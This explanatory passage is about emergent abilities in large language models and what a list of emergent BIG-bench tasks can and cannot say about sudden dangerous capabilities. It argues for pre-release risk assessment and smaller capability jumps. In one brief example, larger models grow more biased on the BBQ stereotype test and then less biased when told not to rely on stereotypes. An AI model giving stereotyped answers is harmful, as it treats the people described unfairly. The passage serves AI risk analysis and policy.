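There is some evidence that harmful behaviour can change abruptly, but it comes from outside the list. Deep Ganguli, a computer scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that larger models "abruptly become more biased" on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Wei and colleagues gave conflicting labels to the two BIG-bench versions of the test. Ganguli also said that models became less biased when researchers told them not to rely on stereotypes, so this example doesn't show a harm that people couldn't control once they had found it.

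The list can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden dangerous ability is. Its annotators labelled 32% of BIG-bench tasks emergent, but contributors didn't choose those tasks to represent dangerous work, and the share more than doubled when the annotators added PaLM. The list does support a more modest rule, that developers and regulators shouldn't skip a test on a larger model just because a smaller one failed it. Anderljung and colleagues' call for risk assessments before release follows from that rule. So does their suggestion that developers avoid large jumps in capability between model generations, since observers had the least chance of seeing a change coming where the gaps between models on the list were widest.
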